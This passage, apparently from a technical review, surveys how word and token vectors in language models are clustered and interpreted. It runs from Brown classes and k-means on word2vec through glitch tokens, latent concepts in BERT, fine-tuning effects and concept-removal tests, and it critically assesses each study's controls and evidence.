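Brown and colleagues printed some of the resulting 1,000 classes that they found particularly interesting and some that they drew at random. The interesting ones include weekdays, months, relatives, units of measurement, and a class made up of *that* and two misspellings of it, *tha* and *theat*. The random ones are more mixed. *Annual*, *monthly*, *daily* and *weekly* share a class, as do *industry*, *fishery*, *Arabia*, *addiction* and *medalist*. Some classes make sense only in terms of neighbouring words. *Depend*, *rely*, *concentrate*, *dwell* and *embark* are presumably together because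 *on* follows them, and *Minister* and *mover* because *Prime* comes before them. The average class has 260 members and the tables show at most ten of each, so readers can learn little about the rarer words even from the random sample.

The classes carried some information that the word counts lacked. Brown and colleagues measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to choose among as the actual next word. Lower is better. On a separate collection of English texts, a word-based model scored 244, a class-based model 271, and a combination of the two 236.

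A year later, Pereira, Tishby and Lee (1993), in *Distributional Clustering of English Words*, used grammatical relations instead of adjacent words. Their data included verbs and their objects from Associated Press news of 1988. In data like these, each noun has a list of proportions, which record how often it is the object of each verb. As the thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* explains, they compared such lists with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

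$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

One of their data sets contained the objects of *fire*, a verb that applies to both missiles and employees. In a made-up example, suppose *missile* is the object of *fire*, *launch* and *hire* in the proportions 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, *rocket* in the proportions 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and *clerk* in the proportions 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence of *missile* from *rocket* is 0.02 and from *clerk* 0.42. The proportion for *fire* is the same for *missile* and *clerk*, so the divergence between them comes entirely from *launch* and *hire*.

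If *clerk* had never occurred with *launch* in the sample, its divergence would have been infinite, so people first adjust the counts to remove zeros. The thesis objects that the divergence between observed proportions is a poor estimate of the divergence between the true ones, with or without that adjustment. (Its author then announces that he will make exactly the same errors himself.)

### K-means on trained vectors

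Word vectors replace these long lists of counts with a few hundred trained numbers, which k-means can cluster directly. The researcher then reads the words nearest to each centre. This makes the clusters look somewhat better than they are, because those words are the most typical members and the researcher doesn't see the doubtful cases near the boundaries.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) connects such groups to training language models to predict the next word. In its theory, long training makes the word vectors line up with the leading components of a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise, minus the column's average. Words that can follow the same contexts get similar rows, and therefore similar vectors. The theory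 assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, which isn't true of practical models.

Tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts were built from children's stories and from Wikipedia articles, and k-means was run on the leading components of each. With 32 groups, the stories yielded a group of past-tense verbs and a group of proper names. With 64 groups, the Wikipedia text yielded a group of numbers and a group of conjunctions. These four groups were selected from the 96, so they don't show how many of the groups are readable.

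Zhao and Thrampoulidis also tried a simpler rule that groups words by the signs of their leading components. Five components, each positive or negative, give up to 32 groups. Most single components made no sense to a reader, but combinations of five to seven yielded groups such as months, units and prepositions. The rule also found readable groups in the vectors of the language model GPT-2. It cuts at zero whether or not there is a gap there, so it can't show that the groups are separated.

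There is better evidence that training produces these groups. In a small transformer trained on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...", the division between animals and plants appeared within 20 passes through the data, while narrower classes, such as things that live in water, took between 40 and 200. This order agrees with the accompanying mathematical analysis, in which larger components emerge earlier.

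### The context decides the kind of group

The groups from the stories and the Wikipedia text were mostly grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to small samples and simple contexts of two to six words. Brown and colleagues had already found that the choice of context changes the classes. Their classes based on adjacent words contain words of the same form, such as *asking*, *telling* and *wondering*. When they counted which words occurred within 500 words of each other, leaving out the closest few, the classes grouped words by topic, such as *attorney*, *counsel*, *trial*, *court* and *judge* in one class and *wall*, *ceiling* and *enclosure* in another. *Perform*, *performed* and *performance* also shared a class, although they can rarely replace one another in a sentence.

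Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, ran the corresponding comparison with skip-gram vectors. They trained on English Wikipedia three times and changed only what counted as a context. One run used a window of two words on each side, another used five, and the third used grammatical relations from an automatic parser. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a two-word window around *discovers* includes *Australian*, which has little to do with discovering, and misses *telescope*. The parser's contexts for *discovers* are *scientist* as its subject, *star* as its object and *telescope* linked to it by *with*.

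The choice changed the five nearest words a great deal:

| Word | Window of five words on each side | Grammatical contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | Dumbledore, hallows, half-blood, Malfoy, Snape | Sunnydale, Collinwood, CalArts, Greendale, Millfield |
| Florida | Gainesville, Fla, Jacksonville, Tampa, Lauderdale | Texas, Louisiana, Georgia, California, Carolina |
| dancing | singing, dance, dances, dancers, tap-dancing | singing, rapping, breakdancing, miming, busking |

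Hogwarts is the school in the Harry Potter books. With the wide window, its nearest neighbors are characters and phrases from those books, while with the grammatical contexts they are other schools, real and fictional. The two-word window gives results in between. For some words, such as *Batman*, the choice of context makes little difference.

The pattern also held beyond hand-picked examples, in a test on word pairs that people had labelled as either of the same kind or merely sharing a topic. The task was to rank the same-kind pairs higher by cosine similarity. Vectors from grammatical contexts did best, followed by those from the two-word window and then the five-word window. But the grammatical vectors did much worse than the window-based ones on analogies, so they aren't better for every task.

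Levy and Goldberg also looked at which contexts had the highest inner product with a word. For *Batman*, these were mostly *Superman*, *Spider-Man* and *Robin* joined to it by a conjunction. Conjunctions tend to join things of the same kind, which may explain why grammatical contexts group such words together.

Levy and Goldberg compared lists of neighbours, not clusters, and such lists can shift when the training text is resampled. But k-means uses the same vectors, so its clusters should lean towards topics when the context is a wide window, and towards words with the same function when the context is grammatical. A cluster of schools therefore depends partly on how someone defined the context. That definition can also introduce errors. With grammatical contexts, the nearest words to *Turing* were *Pauling*, *Hotelling*, *Heting*, *Lessing* and *Hamming*. A reader could label this group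 "scientists" and miss that all the names end in *-ing*, a pattern that Levy and Goldberg suspect comes from part-of-speech tagging errors.

Opposites stay close under either kind of context. They have the same grammatical role, so *aware* and *unaware* share one of Brown's randomly drawn classes. People also discuss them together, so *buy* and *sell* share a topical one. In the PMI equation, two opposites have similar values for most contexts, and their vectors move apart only if the few contexts where one word is more likely than the other outweigh all the rest. Ordinary text rarely provides that much contrast, but the review classification task in Kim's experiment does.

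### Frequency and shared directions

Some of the similarity between word vectors comes from a part they all share, regardless of what the words mean. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined six sets of word vectors and found that this common part, the average vector of the whole vocabulary, is sizeable in every set. In one set of skip-gram vectors, the average has length 1.25, while the typical word vector has length 2.32. Two typical words with nothing else in common would therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.29.

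The shared part affects cosine similarity but not Euclidean distance. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a cosine of 0. Adding $(1,1)$ to both gives $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, whose cosine is 0.8, while the distance between them is still 1.41. K-means on the raw vectors therefore gives the same groups with or without subtracting the average first. If one also scales the vectors to length 1, the order of subtracting and scaling matters.

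A second distortion remains after subtracting the average, and this one affects Euclidean distance. Much of the remaining variation lies along about ten of the 300 directions, and Mu and Viswanath found that a word's position along the first two depends considerably on its frequency. K-means reduces squared distances, so it tends to divide words along the directions in which they vary most. Some of its groups may therefore consist of words that are alike only in frequency.

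Their remedy is to subtract the average vector and then delete the strongest few directions, about one for every hundred numbers in a vector, whereas the usual practice is to delete the weakest directions as noise. They deleted three directions from word2vec vectors and two from GloVe, another widely used set. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons across seven collections of word pairs. When they clustered three lists of concepts with known categories, the share of words in the right category rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for word2vec. For GloVe, it rose by about one point on one list and not at all on the other two.

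Zhao and Thrampoulidis, however, found their readable grammatical groups in the strongest directions, the leading components. The most frequent English words are mostly function words such as *the* and *of*, so removing frequency information may also remove some grammatical information. Whether this helps depends on which groups the researcher wants to find.

### Gender groups after debiasing

Deleting a direction has also been a popular way to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. The standard method, from Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016, measures a word's gender bias by projecting its vector onto the difference between the vectors of *he* and *she*, which shows how far the word lies towards one or the other. It then sets the projection on such a gender direction to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, so *nurse* and *captain* become neutral by that measure.

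Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, used clustering to check whether debiasing had removed gender stereotypes from word vectors. They left out words such as *mother* and *queen*, ranked the rest by their bias in the original vectors, and took the 500 most male-associated and the 500 most female-associated words. They then used k-means to divide these words into two groups. The groups matched the male and female lists with 99.9% accuracy on the original vectors and 92.5% on the debiased ones. A random division would score about 50%. They repeated the test on vectors from GN-GloVe, a method that concentrates gender in the last number of each vector during training so that users can drop it. Accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe vectors.

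Much of the grouping survives because debiasing removes only one of the two terms in the squared distance between words, the squared difference of their gender projections. The other term, the squared distance in all the other directions, is unchanged. Two female-associated words already had similar projections, so they stay about as close as before. *Nurse* no longer lies towards *she*, but it is still near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

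Gonen and Goldberg ran k-means on only 1,000 words, taken from the male and female extremes of a 26,189-word vocabulary. This made the words easier to separate, so the clean division doesn't show that the whole vocabulary falls into two gendered clusters. The groups may also be partly topical. The male-associated words included *rookie*, *training_camp* and *knee_surgery*, and the female-associated words included *bra*, *sew* and *diets*, so k-means could have separated sport from clothing and household matters.

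Even if topic explained the groups, the debiasing would still have failed, because stereotypes are largely topical associations. Two further tests went beyond the most extreme words. A classifier that Gonen and Goldberg trained on 1,000 debiased vectors predicted the original gender association of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before debiasing. Across the vocabulary, the share of male-associated words among a word's neighbours still correlated with its original bias, at 0.69 compared with 0.74 before debiasing.

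Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program that screens job applications could favour men because of stereotyped words, even without access to the applicant's gender. The clusters show that the information such a program could use is still in the vectors, but they didn't test whether any program uses it.

### Tokens that training barely reached

Unlike Gonen and Goldberg, who knew what they were looking for, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across their best-known finding by accident, while checking whether k-means groups of tokens made sense. Tokens are the words and pieces of words into which a language model splits its input, and each has one stored vector, like a word in word2vec. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that many groups among the 50,257 tokens of the GPT models were coherent and persisted when the random starting centres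 changed.

To see what each group was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same few tokens, including *SolidGoldMagikarp*, *TheNitromeFan* and *cloneembedreportprint*, kept coming up for unrelated groups. Oddly, these tokens rarely belonged to the group whose centre they were nearest to.

Many of these tokens lie close to the centre of the entire vocabulary. In GPT-J, an openly available model with the same tokens, the average token is 1.00 from that centre and *SolidGoldMagikarp* only 0.06. This explains how a token can be nearest to the centres of dozens of groups while belonging to only one. Suppose a group's centre lies 0.5 from the overall centre, and each member of the group lies 1 from the overall centre. The members are then typically $\sqrt{1-0.25}\approx 0.87$ from their group's centre, while a token at the overall centre is only 0.5 from it.

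Models also responded strangely when asked to repeat the strange tokens. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat *SolidGoldMagikarp*, it answered "distribute". An earlier GPT-3 model responded to such requests with evasions, unrelated words and sometimes insults. GPT-3's vectors weren't public, so these responses came from different models than the clusters did. A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), tested the models whose vectors were available. Given three examples of correct repetition, GPT-J repeated 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, compared with all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings. The smallest GPT-2 model repeated 18 of the 85 anomalous tokens, and the largest, GPT2-xl, repeated 43.

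Their partial explanation was that the list of tokens came from scraped web text, while the models were trained on a more carefully filtered collection. Some of the strings are the names of Reddit users who posted huge numbers of comments in a forum for counting upwards. Others look like fragments of online shops and game logs. Such strings were common enough in the scraped text to get a token each, but hardly appeared in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) studies the problem more systematically. It defines glitch tokens as those that are in a model's vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from its training, and notes that they have been observed in various models. It detects them by combining an analysis of the vocabulary with signs in the model's weights and with test prompts.

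Position alone does not reliably identify anomalous tokens. In GPT2-xl, Rumbelow and Watkins found them at the opposite extreme, about 3.3 from the overall centre, when the average token was 1.8 away. They suggest that these vectors stayed close to their starting values, and that different models start from different values. This cannot fully explain the pattern in GPT-2, where the same vectors are also used to score possible next tokens, so training keeps lowering the score of a token that never appears. All absent tokens receive nearly the same update, which could keep their vectors close together wherever they end up.

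The vectors in this group are alike mainly because their tokens were almost absent from the training text. The group would still look excellent by the usual criteria. In GPT-J, its core is far tighter than the rest of the vocabulary, and a reader could plausibly label it "usernames and web code". That label describes where the strings came from, which the model had almost no text to learn from. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the same region also contains unprintable control characters, which have nothing to do with usernames.

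Newer models have such tokens too. *AnomaLLMy* (2024) searched GPT-4 for them automatically. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, drew attention to the token *Nameeee*, which the two models wrongly treated as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

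## Groups among words in context

Contextual models give each occurrence of a word its own vector, so a clustering algorithm can put the same word in several groups. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *trump*, with separate groups for the verb, the names of towers and the family name.

Each member of such a cluster is an occurrence of a word, but people still read the members as words. A cluster of 200 occurrences suggests a category if it contains 150 different words, but not if it contains the same word 200 times.

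### Clustering 210,000 occurrences in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied this idea to BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words. They randomly sampled 250,000 sentences, about five million tokens, from a collection of 2018 news. That was far too many tokens for agglomerative clustering with Ward's criterion, because their program's memory use grew with the square of the number of vectors, and 200,000 vectors took about 400 gigabytes.

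They therefore discarded words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words such as *the* and *of*. About 210,000 occurrences remained. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. They then clustered the occurrences separately for each of the 12 layers and for the embedding layer, where the input enters the network.

This filter leaves no word that occurs more than ten times, so there must be at least 21,000 different words, all rare in this sample. It removes common words, which tend to have the most senses, so the results mainly show how BERT groups different rare words, and much less how it divides the uses of one word. Rare words in news are often names, which probably helps explain why so many clusters contain people and places.

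Dalvi and colleagues set the number of clusters to 1,000, which gives an average of 210 word occurrences per cluster. With far fewer clusters, many would have held more than 1,000 occurrences, and with far more, many would have held fewer than five different words. They also tried to choose the number using the elbow rule and the silhouette, but neither gave reliable results. Their choice is sensible for readers, who need clusters of a manageable size, but it isn't evidence that BERT's vectors fall into 1,000 groups with gaps between them.

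### What the annotators read

Reading clusters is slow, so the annotators examined only a random sample of 279 clusters from the final layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words shown larger, alongside sentences containing the words. Their main task was to judge whether the cluster was meaningful, that is, whether its words shared any property of meaning, grammar or spelling. Names of ice-hockey teams would qualify, as would words beginning with *anti*.

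After resolving their disagreements, three annotators judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. They also looked at 187 clusters alongside their siblings, the clusters that the tree would merge them with, and judged that 142 of these pairs (75.9%) would make a meaningful larger group.

Dalvi and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

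Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For the main question, $p_o$ was 0.917 and kappa was 0.61, which implies that $p_e$ was about 0.79. Chance agreement was this high because most answers were yes. The agreement figures are also somewhat higher than direct comparisons between annotators would normally show, because they compare each annotator with the final consolidated answers, which the annotators' own votes helped determine.

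A larger problem is that Dalvi and colleagues report no baseline for the 87.1%, such as ratings for random groups of the same words or for clusters from an untrained network. Random groups would probably get few yes answers, but groups of similarly spelled words could get many. People can read most of the clusters, but without baseline ratings we can't tell how much of that is due to BERT's training.

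Some clusters are quite specific. One contains decimals used as percentages, as in "9.6%", and its sibling contains decimals used for sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Other clusters contain German places, characters from *Game of Thrones*, or superlatives ending in *-est*. The separation of the decimals shows the benefit of contextual vectors most clearly, because a single stored vector for *9.6* could not be in both groups.

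Dalvi and colleagues also found clusters that may reflect bias. One combined *Moms*, *Granny* and *Aunt* with *housekeeper*, *Maid* and *Nanny*. It also included *housekeeping* from a headline that praised welfare staff for "good housekeeping" and had nothing to do with women. They attribute this to associations in BERT's training data. Spelling may have contributed too, since *housekeeping* and *housekeeper* start the same way and could share a word piece whose vector is averaged into the vectors for both words. In another case, BERT's vector for the name *Musa* in a list of footballers fell into a cluster of names from the Arab region, though the sentence gave no information about the player's origin.

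### Grammar, spelling and depth

Dalvi and colleagues described all 1,000 clusters by automatically comparing them with existing categories. A cluster matched a category if at least 90% of the word occurrences in it belonged to that category. In the final layer, 297 clusters (about 30%) matched a part-of-speech tag and 229 matched a pattern of capital letters. Only 39 matched a category in WordNet, a dictionary that organizes words by meaning. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of clusters that matched a tag rose to 50%.

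The 30% and the 87.1% measure different things. A cluster of baseball players is easy to read, but a standard tag would identify its members only as proper nouns. A cluster of singular and plural nouns for foods and plants fails the 90% rule because it spans two tags.

Random groups of 210 occurrences would almost never pass the 90% rule unless a single tag already covered nearly 90% of the text. But most groups would probably pass under a trivial method that puts all occurrences of each word together, because a rare word usually has the same part of speech each time. The tags came from a classifier built on BERT, so they are not fully independent of the clusters, and both may share some of BERT's mistakes.

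The comparison across layers is more informative, because the words, the algorithm and K stay the same. Clusters of words with shared letter sequences were most common in the embedding layer and became steadily rarer after it. Clusters that matched grammatical categories were rare in the lower layers and common in the middle and upper ones. Clusters that matched WordNet were most common in the embedding layer and became less common after the middle layers. Clusters of words that begin a sentence appeared only in the last layers, which surprised Dalvi and colleagues because the embedding layer already contains explicit position information.

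RoBERTa and XLNet, two related models, showed broadly the same progression, although XLNet's matches with grammatical categories fell sharply in its last layers. The evidence for these trends comes almost entirely from the automatic labels. Dalvi and colleagues read only a few clusters from the lower layers, chosen from those that matched WordNet or a psychological word list. These clusters did group words with similar meanings, such as those for family relations or spatial directions.

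### From clusters to labelled data

The annotators' names for the clusters formed a set of 174 labels, 152 of which concern meaning. Dalvi and colleagues used these labels to build the BERT ConceptNet, a collection of 997,195 labelled occurrences from two million further sentences. They first tried assigning each new occurrence to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this was inaccurate, which they attributed to irregular cluster shapes. Ward's method may also have contributed, because it never undoes a merge, so a member can end up closer to another cluster's centre than to its own.

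They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which learns a set of weights for each cluster and turns the weighted sums into probabilities. It had a precision of 75% on held-out data. To improve on this, they kept only assignments with a predicted probability above 0.97. The roughly one million labels are therefore mostly machine predictions that extend human judgements about 279 clusters. Anyone using the data to test another method should expect some errors.

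The team also released a platform, described in *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022), that clusters a model's vectors, suggests standard grammatical labels and gives annotators a form for naming the clusters. Annotators can see example sentences and look words up on Google. This helps them identify an unfamiliar list of footballers, for example, but it also makes it easier to find a theme in a group that may not have one. Nobody has reported testing the platform on random groups, so how often this happens is unknown. For the original annotation, Alam and colleagues mention six linguists, while Dalvi and colleagues mention three annotators.

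### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a particular task, allows a better test of whether a group is learned, because one can cluster the same text with the same algorithm before and after. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues did this in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) for three transformers, BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews, detect hate speech, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used 600 clusters per layer, and in BERT the patterns were similar for other cluster counts between 200 and 1,000.

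The training task changed which groups the clustering algorithm found in BERT. After BERT was trained to tag parts of speech, up to about 84% of the clusters in a layer matched a part-of-speech tag, compared with at most 23% before. When it was trained on sentiment, the share in the final layers fell below 5%.

The sentiment models developed another kind of cluster in their final layers. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences came from reviews labelled positive, and negative if the same held for negative reviews. No layer had clusters of either kind before fine-tuning, but they were common in the upper layers afterwards. Clusters in the hate-speech models similarly divided into toxic and non-toxic, but no such division appeared in the models for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

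This is good evidence that fine-tuning produced the clusters. In the upper layers, however, a word's vector can contain information about the whole sentence, so the clusters may not be groups of positive and negative words. Even *film* may land in a positive cluster if the review is favourable. The clustered sentences were also used for fine-tuning, so some of the division may reflect how well the model had fitted its training labels. Clustering new reviews would show how far the division generalizes.

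Durrani and colleagues also counted how many clusters reappeared after fine-tuning. The overlap was high in the lower layers and vanished towards the top, but even in the embedding layer, only 52% of BERT's clusters had a match. They conclude that fine-tuning substantially changes every layer. The mismatch may instead arise because many clusters lack clear gaps around them, so that small changes in the vectors redraw the boundaries. Clustering the original model's vectors twice, using slightly different samples of text, would help distinguish the two explanations.

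They then tested whether words from the sentiment and hate-speech clusters could change predictions. They put a word from a negative cluster in front of a review that the model had classified as positive and checked whether the prediction flipped. For the five most effective negative clusters in BERT's final layer, it flipped in 43.4% of attempts. In the hate-speech version of ALBERT, words from toxic clusters changed up to 91.5% of non-toxic predictions to toxic, while words from non-toxic clusters never reversed a toxic prediction.

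Durrani and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on trigger words. But they do not report results for neutral words, so part of the effect may come from putting any odd word in front of a sentence. ALBERT's one-sided result does not rule this out, because a model could tend to classify unusual input as toxic. The test also changes the input rather than the cluster, so *awful* could flip a prediction even if the algorithm had put it in a different group.

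### Clusters in models of program code

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, used the method on three models of program code, including CodeBERT. They replaced Ward's method with k-means, which handles more data, and divided about 310,000 tokens into 350 clusters. They too found no clear elbow. They removed very common tokens such as `int` and `;`, which had formed huge, uninformative clusters.

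Code is easier to label than ordinary text because a parser can determine the grammatical role of each token exactly. In CodeBERT's final layer, 328 of the 350 clusters (94%) matched a role under the 90% rule. This figure is not comparable with the 30% for parts of speech in BERT, though it is far higher. The matching clusters covered only 36 different roles, half of those available. If a few roles account for most tokens in the data, many clusters will match them even if the model contributes little.

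Fine-tuning had effects similar to those in text models. Training CodeBERT to label grammatical roles raised the number of matching clusters to 341. Training it to recognize programming languages lowered the number to 295, leaving 55 clusters unmatched, up from 22 before fine-tuning. In the accompanying text, however, the researchers write that unaligned groups fell to two or three. They may be counting a different kind of label.

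Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the clusters stayed similar after changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. They measured the overlap between the old and new clusters as the number of shared members divided by the number in either. When they renamed variables and functions, the average overlap was about 0.67. The lowest overlap was 0.53, in a case that involved reordering statements. Clusters that depended only on names would probably have changed more under renaming, but much of each cluster still depended on details that don't affect what the program does.

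### When a few dimensions dominate the distance

Ward's method and k-means both use squared Euclidean distance, so a dimension that varies much more than the others has much more influence on the groups. Timkey and van Schijndel pointed out this problem in contextual vectors in 2021.

Suppose each vector has 768 numbers, as in BERT. Let 767 of them vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and let one vary with a standard deviation of 30. The average squared distance between two vectors is twice the sum of the variances:

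$$E\,\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2\sum_i\sigma_i^2=2\,(767+900)=3334$$

The single large number accounts for 1,800 of the 3,334, or 54%, so a clustering algorithm would mostly group the occurrences by that number. But the next layer can multiply it by a tiny weight, so the clusters may mostly reflect a difference that has little effect on the model's output.

A number's variation matters here, not its size. Like the shared average of a set of word vectors, a number that is always 100 raises cosine similarities but leaves Euclidean distances unchanged.

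A simple remedy is to standardize each of the 768 numbers by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all contribute equally on average. This also enlarges numbers that barely vary, some of which may be mostly noise, so it is worth clustering both versions and checking which groups appear in each. Dalvi and colleagues do not include standardization in their procedure, although they suggest adjusting for the directions of greatest variation in future work. Most of their clusters are readable, so one meaningless number probably did not determine them all, but standardizing might still move some boundaries.

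### From a cluster to an explained prediction

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues use clusters to explain individual predictions. Their method, Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), works in four steps:

1. It clusters the contextual vectors of the training text with Ward's method, using up to 20 occurrences of each word and 400 or 600 clusters.
2. For a new text, it finds the tokens that most influenced the prediction. It moves the input in 500 small steps from zeros to its real values and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each token along the way. It then keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total influence.
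3. A logistic regression classifier assigns the vector of each selected token to one of the clusters.
4. ChatGPT receives the new text and members of the cluster, and describes what they have in common.

For tasks such as sentiment, models like BERT add a classification token to every text and base the prediction on that token's final vector. This token is usually the most influential in the last layer. Its cluster consists mostly of classification tokens from other texts, so the explanation is a sample of five sentences that the model represents similarly.

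Step 3 provides some indirect evidence about gaps between clusters. Yu and colleagues tested the classifier on occurrences whose cluster they already knew. It was almost always right in the lower layers of BERT, but only 68% of the time in the final layer of the sentiment model, where the correct cluster was among its five best guesses 94% of the time. They conclude that the vectors crowd together in the last layer, which puts the clusters close to each other. If wide gaps surrounded the clusters, the classifier should have made far fewer mistakes.

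In a test with 50 predictions and four annotators, the majority found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's descriptions helped in only 17 cases, made no difference in 29 and hindered understanding in four. Almost all the helpful descriptions were for correct predictions. When the model was wrong, ChatGPT often answered that the sentences had nothing in common. That answer could serve as a warning sign, but the annotators mostly found it unhelpful.

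### Removing a cluster from the decision vector

An explanation can be relevant and helpful without describing what the model used. To test whether the model used a cluster, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average of the cluster's vectors from the final vector of the classification token and had the model predict again. In RoBERTa's sentiment model, this changed 44.0% of the predictions and lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 55.9%, not far above guessing between two classes. In toxicity classification, it changed 46.4% of the predictions. Subtracting random vectors of the same length as a control changed only 0.14% of the sentiment predictions and 0.13% of the toxicity predictions.

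The difference is very large, but the control is weaker than it looks because it matches the size of what is subtracted, but not how much of the original vector is lost. A vector is usually similar to the average of its cluster, so subtracting that average removes much of the vector. A random vector with hundreds of numbers is almost at right angles to the original, so subtracting it removes almost nothing.

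The subtraction may also remove information that is not specific to the cluster. In the same RoBERTa model, 95% of the final-layer clusters were at least 90% positive or at least 90% negative. A positive cluster's average therefore contains whatever the model uses to mark a text as positive, along with anything specific to that cluster, such as praise for the actors. The test shows that the model uses information in the average. Showing that it uses information specific to the cluster would require a comparison with the effect of subtracting another positive cluster's average. The main experiments lack this control.

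Later work used orthogonal projection instead of subtraction. If $h$ is the model's decision vector and $v$ is the cluster's average, the new vector is

$$h_\perp=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

This removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(2,0)$, the fraction is 6/4, so the operation subtracts $(3,0)$ and leaves $(0,4)$. The length of $v$ makes no difference, so $v=(1,0)$ would give the same result.

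Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, used projection to compare three ways of forming groups: k-means, LACOAT's Ward clusters, and a new method based on vector quantization. The new method trains a small network, the encoder, to transform each of the model's vectors $h$ into a new vector $z$. It replaces $z$ with the nearest of 400 stored vectors, $e$, and trains a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the original from $e$. If $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, training minimizes

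$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+0.25\,\lVert z-e\rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the stored vectors. Each stored vector gradually moves towards the average of the outputs assigned to it, much as a centre does in k-means. Items assigned to the same stored vector form a group.

The main benefit of vector quantization is that it needs less memory. For 500,000 vectors, it took about 9 minutes and used 2.5 gigabytes, while k-means took about 7 minutes and used 17.5 gigabytes. Ward clustering needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets.

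The removal test covered three classification tasks and four models. BERT and RoBERTa had been fine-tuned for each task, while Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 received only instructions in a prompt. On AG News, where the model sorts news into four topics, removing the group's direction had these effects:

| Model | Measure | Vector quantization | K-means | LACOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Change in confidence | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
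| RoBERTa | Predictions changed | 87.5% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| BERT | Change in confidence | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| BERT | Predictions changed | 87.9% | 33.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama 2 | Change in confidence | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Llama 2 | Predictions changed | 35.4% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Change in confidence | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5 | Predictions changed | 19.6% | 20.4% | 19.0% |

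RoBERTa's values are close to those expected if the model had lost all information about the topic. If confidence means the probability of the originally predicted class, such a loss would lower it from nearly 1 to 0.25 with four classes, a drop of about 0.75. With two classes, the drop would be about 0.5, and RoBERTa's values on the two-class tasks were between 0.47 and 0.50. Since all three methods come close to these limits, the test can hardly show which finds the best groups.

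Llama 2's results are harder to interpret. Removing the direction changed about 35% of its predictions but changed its confidence by only 0.01 to 0.03. This could happen if the possible answers had nearly equal probabilities. With probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, for example, a shift of 0.02 is enough to change the answer. Alternatively, the measure may compare the confidence in the old answer with the confidence in the new one, which could be similar even if the answers differ. Either way, the small change in confidence doesn't show that the direction is unimportant to Llama 2's predictions.

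Yu and colleagues report no control in which they removed random directions. Removing them would probably have changed very little, because projecting a random direction out of a vector of 768 numbers typically leaves about 99.9% of its length. Projecting out a direction that has a cosine of 0.95 with the vector leaves only 31%. If removing the group's average had a much larger effect than removing a random direction, that would therefore show that the average points roughly the same way as the decision vector, which the method of forming groups almost guarantees. A fairer control would be to remove the average of a different group with a similar cosine to the decision vector, ideally one from the same class.

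Even without a control, comparing the three methods can be informative, because they use the same operation and differ only in the direction they remove. For Llama 2 on toxicity, removal changed 13.6% of the predictions with vector quantization, 5.8% with LACOAT and 3.6% with k-means, so the choice of direction clearly matters there. But vector quantization averages the encoder's outputs, while the other two methods average the model's own vectors. Although Yu and colleagues designed the encoder to stay close to the model's original space, part of the advantage may come from the encoder's transformation and not from better groups.

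They also compared their groups with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. They grouped the tokens of a newer Qwen model by their strongest feature and removed the average of each group. On movie reviews, this changed 2.1% of the predictions, compared with 44.2% for vector quantization.

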